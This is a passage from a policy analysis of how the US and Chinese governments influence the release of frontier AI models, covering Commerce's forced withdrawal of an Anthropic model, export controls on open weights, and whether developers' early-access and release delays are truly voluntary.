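Commerce could act against Anthropic because closed models stay on computers that the company controls or rents. It had no such control over Kimi K3. A 2025 American rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. The government withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang say that Washington has no legal tool for controlling model weights, but after the action against Anthropic, that can only be true of weights that are already public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and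 Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after publication, but only at the right points in the supply chain.

Closed release gives a government more power over a model than open release. If the Commerce Department had found a serious danger in GLM-5.3 in September, it could have restricted American companies that hosted the model, but it could not have deleted copies already downloaded. By July, some people in Washington were discussing a ban on open-weight models from certain countries. A ban could protect American businesses from insecure software, but it would probably not stop a criminal abroad who already had the files.

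In these cases, only the American government is known to have forced a company to withdraw a model. The Chinese government wrote public rules, consulted companies first and offered automatic licences for the releases it wanted to encourage. The cases therefore don't fit the simple picture of a commanding Chinese state and a hands-off American one. But a phone call from an official would leave no public record in either country, and Chinese companies may have more to fear from ignoring such a call.

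### When a voluntary practice stops being voluntary

A practice is voluntary if a developer can decline it without fear of punishment. Companies judge that risk by both the wording of an order and what the government has done to other companies.

A developer deciding whether to give officials early access can weigh the delay against the risk of refusing. Suppose access would delay a release by five days, and refusal might lead to a forced withdrawal lasting 19 days, as Anthropic's did. If a day of withdrawal does as much harm to the developer as a day of delay, refusing is the worse choice when the chance of withdrawal exceeds about 26%. A day of withdrawal probably does more harm, because customers may already have built products on the model. If it does three times as much, the threshold falls to about 9%.

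Commerce acted against Anthropic under export-control law, so the withdrawal was not necessarily a penalty for refusing early access. It could still influence other developers, who learned the government was willing to take a model off the market. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 after seeing this happen to its closest competitor. OpenAI may have thought the request was justified, but its compliance under those conditions is weak evidence of a voluntary norm.

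This also weakens developers' influence over the institutes that test their models. A threat to delay access to the next model is much less effective if refusing access might provoke another part of the government.

Registration is compulsory in China, so it is not evidence of a release norm. Z.ai's two-week delay is harder to classify. No public rule required it, but Z.ai had taken part in the ministry's talks only weeks earlier, when officials were considering whether to bar public release altogether. A company in that position has good reason to show that it can manage the risks itself.

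The best evidence that the framework is voluntary in practice as well as on paper would be a developer turning down the American request and releasing its model without consequences. The administration has not published the details of the framework, so outsiders can't tell how many developers have refused or what happened afterward.

### The state, the firm or the model

Dangerous ability seems to explain why developers first became cautious. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 scored below 35% on ExploitBench, and their developers released the weights without announcing a delay for safety. GLM-5.3 scored 54% in Z.ai's test and Mythos Preview scored 57% in CAISI's, and their developers restricted access at first. Four models are too few to establish a threshold.

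Anthropic kept Mythos Preview closed as a precaution, while Z.ai waited two weeks and then let anyone download GLM-5.3. The models had similar scores, so ability does not explain the difference in caution. Timing may explain part of it. Mythos Preview was the first model that could build such sophisticated attacks by itself, but better closed models already existed when GLM-5.3 came out, so Z.ai could argue that its release added less to the danger.

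Business models are another likely reason. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so limiting access fits the way it makes money. Z.ai relies on open release to win foreign customers, so a long delay would have hurt its business more. State policy reinforced this incentive, since Chinese leaders were encouraging open source at the time and had not yet introduced controls on it.

The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash could help show whether the ministry's talks or the full model's hacking ability mattered more in Z.ai's decision to delay the full model's weights. Z.ai released Flash's weights under the MIT licence while it was still holding back the full model's. If Flash is much worse at hacking, Z.ai was probably responding to ability, since a company mainly trying to reassure officials would have had reason to delay both. If Flash is nearly as good, the delay looks more like an attempt to reassure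 officials.

Another test would be whether a Chinese company that the ministry did not call in, such as Moonshot, also held back the weights of a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 and explained why. If it did, Z.ai's delay would start to look like a norm among Chinese developers. The interim registration rule now makes this harder to observe, because a developer that delays a release may only be completing its registration.
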